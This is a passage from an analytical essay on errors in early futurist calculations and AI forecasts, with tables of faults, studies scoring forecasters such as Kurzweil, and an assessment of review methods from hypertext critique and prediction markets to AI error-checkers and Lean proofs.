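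| Hanson: in the next growth mode, output doubles in weeks | 1998 | wrong inference | Armstrong | 14 years | disputed |
| Kurzweil: the brain makes 2 × 10^16 calculations per second | 1999 | wrong input | Carlsmith | 21 years | corrected by others |
| Moravec: knowledge and computer speed become infinite together | 1999 | wrong model | Finney | under a year | disputed |
| Yudkowsky: planets of computers fit inside a warp bubble | 1999 | wrong inference | Hanson | ten hours | disputed |
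| Lloyd: energy limits a kilogram to 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second | 2000 | wrong model | Jordan | 17 years | corrected by others |
| Bradbury: the cost of simulating one second of brain activity | 2001 | slip | Yudkowsky | 54 minutes | corrected by author |
| Bradbury: the galaxy has 240,000 Earth-like planets | 2002 | slip | Kitchen | same day | corrected by author |
| Kurzweil: a line through past milestones shows that change will keep accelerating | 2005 | wrong inference | Modis | not known | disputed |
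| Yudkowsky: the genome holds at most 25 megabytes of meaning | 2007 | wrong model | readers and author | under a year | corrected by author |

Counting the rows by error and fate gives this:

| | Corrected by author | Corrected by others | Disputed | Left standing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Wrong input | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong model | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
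| Wrong inference | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| No error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 20 |

Authors corrected only faults that a calculation could settle, namely two slips and a bound that the author's own simulation contradicted. No author corrected a wrong inference. Critics found 13 of the 18 faults. Where the delay before a fault was found is known, it was either less than a year or at least 14 years. Faults seem to have come to light either while people were still discussing the text or when a specialist returned to the subject with better data or a new method.

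At least five of the 18 faulty calculations still came close to a reasonable answer: Merkle's energy estimate, Moravec's brain figure, Moravec's funding plans, Bradbury's simulation cost and the genome bound.

I chose these texts from the famous ones that survived, partly because they made good case studies. A dull, correct calculation that nobody answered was unlikely to get into the table, so the counts show which errors occurred but cannot give an error rate for the whole literature. Some entries are also matters of judgement. Solomonoff did revise two other inputs, and someone else might list the genome bound as disputed because Worden still defends a slow limit on evolution.

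### Drawing a fair sample

A researcher could get a better count from the archives of the mailing lists and newsgroups. They could search for powers of ten and words such as "MIPS", "watts" and "doubling", then keep every message that combines at least two figures to calculate a new one. From these they would draw 200 calculations at random, whether famous or not. Two people would rework each one separately before reading any replies, then look for corrections posted within a year of the message.

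If 30 per cent of the sample contained an error, the true rate would probably be within about six percentage points of that. For a random sample of 20, the margin would be about 20 points.

Using two readers also gives a way to estimate the errors that both of them miss. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second reader has caught half of the first reader's errors, so we can guess that 30 is half of the total:

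40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the two readers found 50 errors, which leaves about ten that neither saw. This estimate works only if the readers miss errors independently. If both had believed in 1998 that neurons fire 100 times a second, neither would have questioned Bostrom's input, so the true total would probably be higher than the formula's estimate.

### Collections of AI forecasts

Other people have collected and scored forecasts on a larger scale. Armstrong and Sotala used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled for the Singularity Institute. It contained 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range.

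The predicted dates for AI commonly differed by 50 years, so most had to be wrong. About a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. The study also tested the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life, which is evidence against the theory.

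The study also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts', but this rested on a misread spreadsheet. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) pointed out that the public data had no column for expertise. One column recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than on a model or an argument. The study had apparently counted the 62 predictions marked this way as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts', which put Moravec and Kurzweil in both groups.

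The mistake had gone uncorrected for four years. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and credited it to the decision to publish the data. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
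| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Of the groups, people trying to build a general AI expected it soonest, either because they knew more or because optimists choose that work. However, Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse".

Sotala argued that experts still looked like poor forecasters, because they disagreed so much and many had already been wrong. That is fair, but in 2012 the study could measure disagreement much better than accuracy, because 80 of its 95 predictions had not yet failed. A typical forecast of "20 years" made in 2010 would not reach its date until 2030.

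### Who gets into the collection

Muehlhauser (2016), reviewing past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, looked at who had made the 65 predictions in an edited version of the same database. Eighteen came from a close group of 1990s futurists who met on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat (the Extropians list under a later name) and SL4, or corresponded with people on them. Another 23 came from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, and five from the founders of AI research. Muehlhauser gives 29 for the rest, but that would bring the total to 75. The right number is probably 19, which brings the total to 65 and fits the statement that the three named groups supply about 70 per cent.

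The people who collected the predictions worked for an institute that Yudkowsky, one of those futurists, had helped to found. Muehlhauser warned that people from another network might have found a rather different set. For the years 1971 to 1992, the collection has only three individual predictions, two of them Moravec's, and all three extrapolate computer power to the level of the brain.

Famous forecasts can also misrepresent what most experts thought. Writers often quote a 1970 magazine article in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicts a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found several plain errors in the article, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42 per cent expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*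 finds that people who make public predictions tend to name earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys.

### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains enough predictions for 2009 that readers could score its accuracy. Armstrong split them into 172 statements and asked for volunteers to assess them. According to the method notes for *Assessing Kurzweil*, 18 people volunteered and nine took part. Each received the statements in a different random order and marked them on a five-point scale from true to false.

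*Assessing Kurzweil* reports that the nine volunteers judged 42 per cent of Kurzweil's predictions true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers, recruited through another website, put the figures at 30 and 57 per cent. Kurzweil's own marking was far more generous, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* quotes it as 89 of 108 predictions "entirely correct" and 13 more essentially correct, or 94 per cent in total.

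Part of the gap comes from how the markers divided the text. For example, one passage predicts intelligent roads for long-distance travel but says that local roads will still be conventional. A volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which makes the passage half right if it counts as two predictions but wrong if it counts as one. A forecaster can also raise the score by adding safe statements, so a percentage is hard to interpret without some idea of how hard the predictions were. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was much better than chance for claims this specific, and considered Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing his own predictions.

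Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 from the same book, and 34 volunteers rated more than half of them plainly false.

An older collection of forecasts gives a similar result. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that might arrive by 2000, and wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. Open Philanthropy reports that about 45 per cent of the forecasts came true, but warns that many were ambiguous and that nobody recorded at the time how surprising they would have seemed to experts.

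### Recent forecasts were too cautious

The latest evidence suggests that most forecasters underestimated AI progress, in contrast to the overestimates above. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and only the heads of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic.

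In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasters on the same panel predicted lower scores. AI systems reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In a survey from December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026, and Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

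Todd traces many of the misses to one input, the rate of progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, but forecasters did not know whether the faster trend would last, and Todd often chose a value halfway between the old rate and the new one. The faster trend continued. Cotra had made much the same mistake about algorithms in Bio Anchors. Because the misses share an input, they are closer to one failure than to many independent ones.

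Forecasts of economic effects were more accurate. Most forecasters expected little change in employment or total output by now, and Todd finds that they were right.

The choice of forecasts can still reverse the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions, and only one of the five settled by August 2026 had come true. The failures included claims that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, also overestimated the pace, though not by much. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario had forecast. They later raised that estimate to about 75 per cent.

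Sceptics have poor prediction records too. Luu recalls in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* that Zitron, a prominent critic, called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue grew by 22 per cent the following year.

### Why a score does not settle who reasoned well

A forecast can come true even when the reasoning behind it is bad. Bostrom's dates for supercomputers held up, though he admitted he had little basis for the later ones. Errors may cancel out, or a faulty step may barely affect the answer, as when a wrong estimate of the brain's computing power shifts a date by only a few years.

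Careful forecasts can also be wrong. Cotra's calculation was sound, but one wrong growth rate made its date wrong. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) found that the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded AI as a field, was reasonable for its time but wildly inaccurate. And events that a forecaster correctly gives a 30 per cent chance will still happen about three times in ten, so one such event doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

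A small example shows how much one success should count. Suppose half of all forecasting arguments are sound. Sound ones produce a correct date 60 per cent of the time, and unsound ones do so 25 per cent of the time, by luck. After one correct forecast, the chance that the argument was sound is

0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.25) = 71 per cent

which is not much above the 50 per cent we started with. Three independent successes would raise it to 93 per cent, but one person's forecasts are rarely independent. This is a reason to mark the reasoning as well as the result. In a 2022 review, Luu, in *futurist predictions*, did both, recording what each futurist relied on. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent, and according to Luu relied on treating quantum physics, computers and biotechnology as cures for everything.

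### Errors in other people's calculations

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper about estimates of very unlikely disasters, gathered figures from several fields on how often people make mistakes in calculations.

| What researchers checked | Share with errors |
|---|---|
| Drug doses in hospitals | 1 to 2% |
| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | about 11% |
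| Spreadsheets in real use | about 88% |
| Biomedical papers later retracted | 0.006% |
| The same, if every journal received the scrutiny of the best ones | 0.1 to 1% |

The figures differ so much partly because they count different things. If a spreadsheet has a thousand formulas and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.998^1000, or 86 per cent. Most of those errors may be trivial. A journal retracts a paper only for a serious fault that someone has noticed, so the retraction rate is a minimum for the rate of serious errors.

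Ord and his colleagues guessed that a careful person makes a mistake in about one simple calculation in a thousand. A back-of-envelope estimate has perhaps five steps, so about one estimate in 200 would contain a slip. At the hospital rate of 1 per cent per step, it would be about one in 20. Short calculations are therefore less prone to arithmetic mistakes than spreadsheets. No comparable rate exists for bad inputs and models.

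Such faults can last for decades. In one of the paper's examples, biologists miscounted human chromosomes as 48 instead of 46 for more than 30 years. In another, American weapon designers, who were experts with strong reasons to get it right, predicted in 1954 that a hydrogen bomb would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium.

### When the argument is less certain than its answer

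Ord and colleagues used these error rates to argue that a very small probability is often not believable, even if the calculation behind it looks perfect. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if its own argument is sound. The probability we want is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. We think there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. Then

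P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6

The result is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so lowering the report's figure would hardly change it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 at a conference on catastrophic risks. Even with a probability that low, the same allowance for flaws would still give a result of one in a million.

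The paper applied this to a real case. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists calculated that the chance of its destroying the Earth was below 2 × 10^-9 a year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, the chance of at least one error was

1 − 0.9999^30 ≈ 0.3 per cent

more than a million times the risk they had calculated. The argument did have a gap. It relied on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be around to observe a world where they had. Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had run for five years. Their repaired estimate was lower still, below 10^-12 a year.

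The weak point of the method is P(X | not A), since we rarely know how likely a disaster is if the safety argument fails. A flawed argument often has a true conclusion, as the Brookhaven case shows. Ord and colleagues admit that they can give only illustrative values. They also consider the objection that their own argument may be flawed. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that it is, and that we should take the report at its word, the estimate becomes

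0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6 ≈ 10^-7

which is still a hundred times the original.

For most forecasts about AI the correction is smaller, because the probabilities are not tiny. It can still matter when a model all but rules something out. Suppose a model gives a 5 per cent chance of human-level AI by a certain year. A reader thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong, and would put the probability at 30 per cent in that case. The reader's overall probability should be

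0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15 per cent

or three times what the model says. The same reasoning lowers a forecast of near certainty.

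## Which review practices would have caught the errors

Critics found most of the faults in these calculations, but often many years late, and many later readers never saw the corrections. Two of the futurists, Drexler and Hanson, had worked on this problem before most of the calculations existed. Drexler wanted readers of any text to see what its critics had written, and Hanson wanted critics to be able to bet against a claim.

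### Linking a criticism to the text

In 1987 Drexler proposed electronic publishing based on hypertext, which is text with links that a reader can follow. *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson 1990) summarised the plan. A critic could link a criticism directly to any published item, and readers could decide what to read using the ratings of earlier readers they respected. The World Wide Web, which arrived a few years later, has links, but the author of a page chooses them, so a page with a wrong figure has no link to the correction unless the author adds one. Breeden, reviewing Drexler's paper after the web had spread, noted that the proposed system was more complex than the web and did not yet exist.

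Ka-Ping Yee, a programmer at the University of Waterloo and the Foresight Institute, came close to building it with CritLink, a program that let any user attach a note to any phrase on any web page. Posting as ping (1999), he wrote that the service dated from July 1997. Readers saw the notes only if they requested a page through the CritLink server, which fetched the page and added them.

McCluskey, who had read Bostrom's draft, wrote CritMail, a companion to Crit that converted email archives into web documents so readers could attach notes to particular passages in old messages. This would have suited the Extropians list, whose archive still contains Bradbury's wrong figure for simulating a brain, with the correction in a separate message. But none of the corrections described so far came through Crit.

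The design also depended on a single server. A correspondent complained that the server was slow and that all the notes vanished whenever it failed, and Yee, again posting as ping (1999), agreed. In a transcript from the Bootstrap Institute, computing pioneer Doug Engelbart's organisation, a speaker presents the software on a day when the site was down.

Hanson promoted something simpler, a button that used a search engine to find pages linking to the one on the screen. It needed no central store of notes, but it relied on a feature that version 3.0 of the Netscape browser disabled. Authors could also add the button to their own pages, but they could then adjust the search to choose which critics appeared.

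Links would have helped with all four kinds of error, but only once somebody had found one. For example, later readers could have learned from a note beside Yudkowsky's series of doublings that he no longer thought it a plausible scenario.

### Betting on the answer

In *Idea Futures*, Hanson (1996) says academics gain more from telling a good story than from being right, and he calls peer review "just another popularity contest". His own proposal, which he dates to the autumn of 1988, is a market where people buy and sell bets on a scientific question. A judge can settle the bets later, and until then the odds show what people willing to risk money believe. Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift most geologists rejected, could have offered to bet at odds that implied a 20 per cent chance of being right. Geologists who called the theory impossible would have had to bet against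 him or leave the odds at 20 per cent.

In another of Hanson's examples, a laboratory spends $300,000 to find out whether the mass of the neutrino, a very light particle, is above a certain value. The market's estimate of the chance that it is stands at 4 per cent, but the experiment shows that it almost certainly is not. The laboratory quietly bets against a high mass, which lowers the estimate to 2.5 per cent, and then publishes its result. When the estimate falls to 0.7 per cent, the laboratory starts selling its bets and makes $400,000.

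Hanson does not give the size of the stake. A bet that pays a dollar if the mass is low costs the laboratory 96.75 cents on average and sells for 99.3 cents, a gain of 2.55 cents. It therefore needs

$400,000 ÷ $0.0255 ≈ 15.7 million bets

which cost about $15 million. Confirming what most people already believe earns very little for each dollar at risk, while overturning a popular belief can earn a lot. In 1998 a neuroscientist who knew that most neurons fire far less than 100 times a second would have had valuable information, if a market on the question had existed.

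Real markets on such questions faced legal obstacles. The United Kingdom was the only country Hanson knew of that allowed betting on anything besides sports, though people could play a version of his idea as a game on the web.

Scientists later tried Hanson's idea in psychology. According to an account quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Gambling can save science* (2015), the economist Anna Dreber and colleagues came across Hanson's paper and in 2012 arranged for markets to accompany a large project that repeated published experiments. In a later round, researchers repeated 21 social-science studies from *Nature* and *Science*. The market predicted very well which results would hold up, according to Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018).

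*Prediction Markets for Science* (2015), a post on the statistics blog Simply Statistics, objected that only an experiment can show whether a hypothesis is true, and that few of the people betting will have run one. In the psychology markets, somebody was about to run the experiment, so the bets could be settled soon, but someone who bet in 1998 on human-level AI by 2030 would have had to wait 32 years. Odds also don't show which step of an argument is wrong. Markets are therefore better suited to testing whether a conclusion is believable than to finding a slip or a bad input.

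### Referees

Editors have tested referees by planting errors in manuscripts. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishers, describes a trial published in 2008 in which Sara Schroter and colleagues put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. According to the article, reviewers found an average of between 2.6 and 3.0 major errors in each paper, or about a third. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues added eight errors to one paper. According to *The Peer Review Process*, a history of refereeing, no reviewer found more than five. Reviewers found two on average, and it made no difference whether they knew the authors' names or had to sign their reports.

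If each referee finds a third of the errors, and they miss them independently, three referees together find

1 − (⅔)³ = 70 per cent

In practice they would find fewer, because all three tend to notice the easy errors and miss the hard ones.

Referees may be particularly poor at catching wrong inferences. William Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers an invented manuscript in 1998, and *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* reports that 68 per cent did not notice that its results didn't support its conclusions. Hanson's date of 2150 for explosive growth was a wrong inference of this kind.

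These trials all used medical papers, which may be harder to check than a short calculation. Even then, finding a fault does not ensure that the author will address it. An editor can refuse to publish until the author answers a criticism, but Moravec's ratio of brain to retina stayed in print after Sandberg had questioned it.

### Paying for a check

Volunteers read what interests them, so someone may have to pay to have everything else checked. The ERROR programme at the University of Bern, which began in 2024, pays specialists to look for mistakes in published papers, with larger rewards for more serious mistakes. Software companies offer similar rewards for finding security holes. Somebody has to judge how serious each mistake is, which is much easier for a slip than for a wrong model. For example, the $250 prize for checking the argument about the brain's energy efficiency was split,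 and the dispute remained unresolved.

Open Philanthropy put more work into checking. It had Carlsmith spend a long time on one question and consult more than 30 experts. It also published notes of conversations, such as the one with Wolpert, so readers could compare what an expert had said with the report. This is a good way to find wrong inputs, and it is how the high firing rates in the 1990s estimates finally came under scrutiny.

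Training alone had not been enough, since Sandberg had used a similar rate himself. Even Carlsmith's report repeats Sandberg's wrong value for the Landauer limit. Experts mostly answer the questions they are asked and may not think to check a division copied from another paper, so somebody still has to redo the arithmetic.

### Publishing the model

Readers could rework Bostrom's dates on paper, but to rework a forecast that comes from thousands of simulated futures, they need the program. *AI 2027* published its program in April 2025. That June, titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, examined it in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). titotal found the program fairly simple, with only about 300 lines of code, and kept discovering more problems.

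One of the main targets was a growth curve for the length of the tasks that AI can complete, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose each takes 10 per cent less. The doubling times then add up to

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10

times the first one. If the first doubling takes five months, the curve reaches infinity after 50 months, whether it starts from tasks that take a person an hour or a second. The choice of curve therefore matters far more than today's level of ability. Yudkowsky's series of 1996 has the same form, except that there each doubling takes half as long as the last.

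The code was available to everyone, but few people would have read it this closely. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another reader recalls running the simulation and switching off the accelerating curve because it looked suspicious, but not realising how odd it was and missing several of the other problems. The team had also circulated drafts widely before publication, yet an outsider with modelling experience and a lot of spare time still found things to correct.

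Eli Lifland, one of the forecast's authors, checked the critique for errors before it appeared. He had already released an updated model on 8 June, which titotal thought answered some but not most of the objections. The team replied briefly at first and later at length. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* thanks titotal for finding a few mistakes, disagrees with most of the other criticisms and denies that they make the model bad. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the commentator thezvi noted that Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, had moved his median date from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication, not because of the critique.

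The authors acknowledged some specific mistakes, but the argument about the choice of model continued, as it usually had in the 1990s. Publishing the code did make that argument more precise, because both sides could see what the model assumed and what happened when they changed those assumptions.

### AI checkers

AI has become much better at finding errors since 2025. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected 91 errors that had led researchers to correct or retract their papers. The best AI model found 21 per cent of them, and only 6 per cent of its complaints matched a known error. A year later, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, took 29 errors in equations and proofs from the same collection. A single query to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them. Google's review tool,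 which divides a paper into parts and examines each one closely, found 26. Some of the improvement arose because the later test left out other kinds of error, such as duplicated images, and used a grader that accepted different descriptions of the same mistake.

Other researchers plant the errors themselves. In *FLAWS* (2025), each planted error undermines one of a paper's main claims, and GPT-5 was allowed to name ten suspect passages. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker on GPT-5 and asked human experts to judge its complaints about published AI papers. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) covered eight fields in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. In the newest tests, both from November 2026, Litvak used psychology papers in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues used astrophysics and machine learning papers in *Auditing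 AI peer reviewers*.

| Test | Errors to find | Found by the best system | False alarms, as a share of its complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues, May 2025 | 91 real | 21% | up to 94% |
| *FLAWS*, November 2025 | 713 planted | 39% | not measured |
| Bianchi and colleagues, December 2025 | 90 planted | 60% | 17% |
| Jayaram and colleagues, June 2026 | 29 real | 90% | not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues, June 2026 | planted, in eight fields | 72% | not measured |
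| Litvak, November 2026 | 100 planted | 71% | not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 planted | 71% | 3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 planted | 81% | 13% |

The false-alarm figure for the first test is a maximum, because a complaint that matches no known error may still be correct. The errors also differ in difficulty, so the table shows a trend rather than a ranking. Models newer than those in the table are already in use, so today's shares are probably higher.

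Slips are now the easiest kind of error to catch. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code detailed instructions, it wrote small programs to recalculate the figures and found 91 per cent of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers. When they gave it only a one-sentence request for a referee report, it wrote no programs and found 42 per cent. A recalculation would have exposed the unspent salaries in Moravec's funding plans, and comparing the ratios in Sandberg's comment with his conclusion would have shown that he had the direction wrong.

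AI can also catch some wrong inputs. One paper that Bianchi and colleagues checked gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs of examples. The AI checker flagged this because the real figure is about 0.3 million. The paper's figure was 100 times too large, an error as large as the smallest estimate of the error in Bostrom's firing rate. But the checker could not search the web, so the right figure had to come from its training. A model trained on what people had written by 1998 would probably have missed the error in Bostrom's 100 spikes a second, as his readers did.

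If an input comes from a cited source, the checker has to read it. In the astrophysics test, Claude Code could download papers but never did, and it found 27 per cent of the citation errors. A system that had to retrieve each cited paper found 47 per cent.

Omissions are much harder to detect. Together, all the systems in Litvak's test caught 93 of the 100 errors, and Litvak had made each of the other seven by deleting information from a paper. If the eleven systems in the main results had missed errors independently, all eleven would have missed the same error about once in 6,500 errors, but they did so seven times in 100. Wrong models often leave something out too. For example, Sandberg's argument for waiting until the universe cools left out the other places where heat could go.

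Using a different kind of checker can help more than running the same one again. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times and found no additional errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 55 years. Leading models found nothing wrong with an early draft in twelve rounds of checks, but OSVerify, a specialised checker, then found an error that affected three places and suggested fixes.

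False alarms are still a problem in mathematics, which makes up most of a back-of-envelope estimate. In tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, 30 per cent of the mathematical errors that leading systems reported in the astrophysics papers were false alarms, as were 67 per cent of those in the machine-learning papers. Google offered its tool to people submitting papers to a theoretical computer science conference. About 12 per cent of survey respondents said it had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix, but only 56 per cent considered its comments mostly or entirely factual.

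### Machine-checked proof

A proof assistant such as Lean can rule out mistakes in a derivation. The user writes the definitions, the claim and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms. Reviewers then only need to check whether the formal claim means what its author intended.

Formalizing a proof in Lean can expose errors that readers have missed for decades. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (2026), Tooby-Smith set out to add a widely cited 2006 physics paper to a library of checked results, expecting an easy job. The 2006 paper gives a condition meant to guarantee that a certain physical model is stable. Tooby-Smith found a case that meets the condition but is unstable, so the paper's main theorem is false. The error affects only borderline cases, and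 he doesn't expect it to do much damage to later work.

A proof assistant would have caught some of the futurists' harmless slips, such as the missing constant in Kurzweil's double exponential and the reversed inequality in Hanson's growth model.

Yin, Taylor and colleagues (2026) write in *AxQM* that the step from physical things to mathematical objects is "not something a proof assistant can check, even in principle". Their example is proving that an object accelerating steadily from rest travels a distance of ½at². Someone can define "distance travelled" as ½at² and then prove that it equals ½at². The proof assistant Lean accepts this, although it contains no physics. A proper version would start from the acceleration and derive the distance.

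A proof assistant could confirm that Bostrom multiplied his figures for the brain correctly, but not that the figures were right. The multiplication would be just as valid with a firing rate of one spike per second, or a million. Similarly, Yudkowsky's genome bound could have been proved flawlessly from the assumption that each death removes one mutation, without testing that assumption. Formal proof might still have helped indirectly, because he would have had to list the assumption separately, where a reader could more easily have questioned it.

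People also make mistakes when they translate a claim into formal language. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that people had translated and reviewed by hand. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In seven other cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, that the theorem needed to be true.

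An ordinary computer calculation offers less protection against error than a proof assistant. Zheng (2026), in *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, examined the code behind a proof published in a mathematical physics journal and found 11 defects that affect the proof. The theorem may still be true, but the published calculation does not prove it.

### The case against stricter review

Formal review could have kept much of this work from appearing. A referee would have had good reason to reject Yudkowsky's series of doublings, for example. But the series gave Hanson and Sullivan something definite to criticise, and economists now use data to try to answer the questions the two critics raised about the returns to research.

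Referees might also have accepted texts that contained errors, as *Nature* did when it published Lloyd's limit on a one-kilogram computer. They might well have accepted the genome bound, because it drew on a published biology paper.

Informal replies could be much faster than journal review. Yudkowsky took 54 minutes to question Bradbury's figure, but such speed depended on the right person reading the message that day, and the author was free to ignore the reply.

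Authors can now get a quick, cheap AI check before posting, without giving an editor the power to stop them. In Litvak's test, a review by GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper, compared with about $50 for a commercial service that found fewer errors. The time it takes to read the results is a bigger burden than the price. At its high-reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on ten papers and caught 71 of the planted errors, but nobody has checked how many of its other comments were right.
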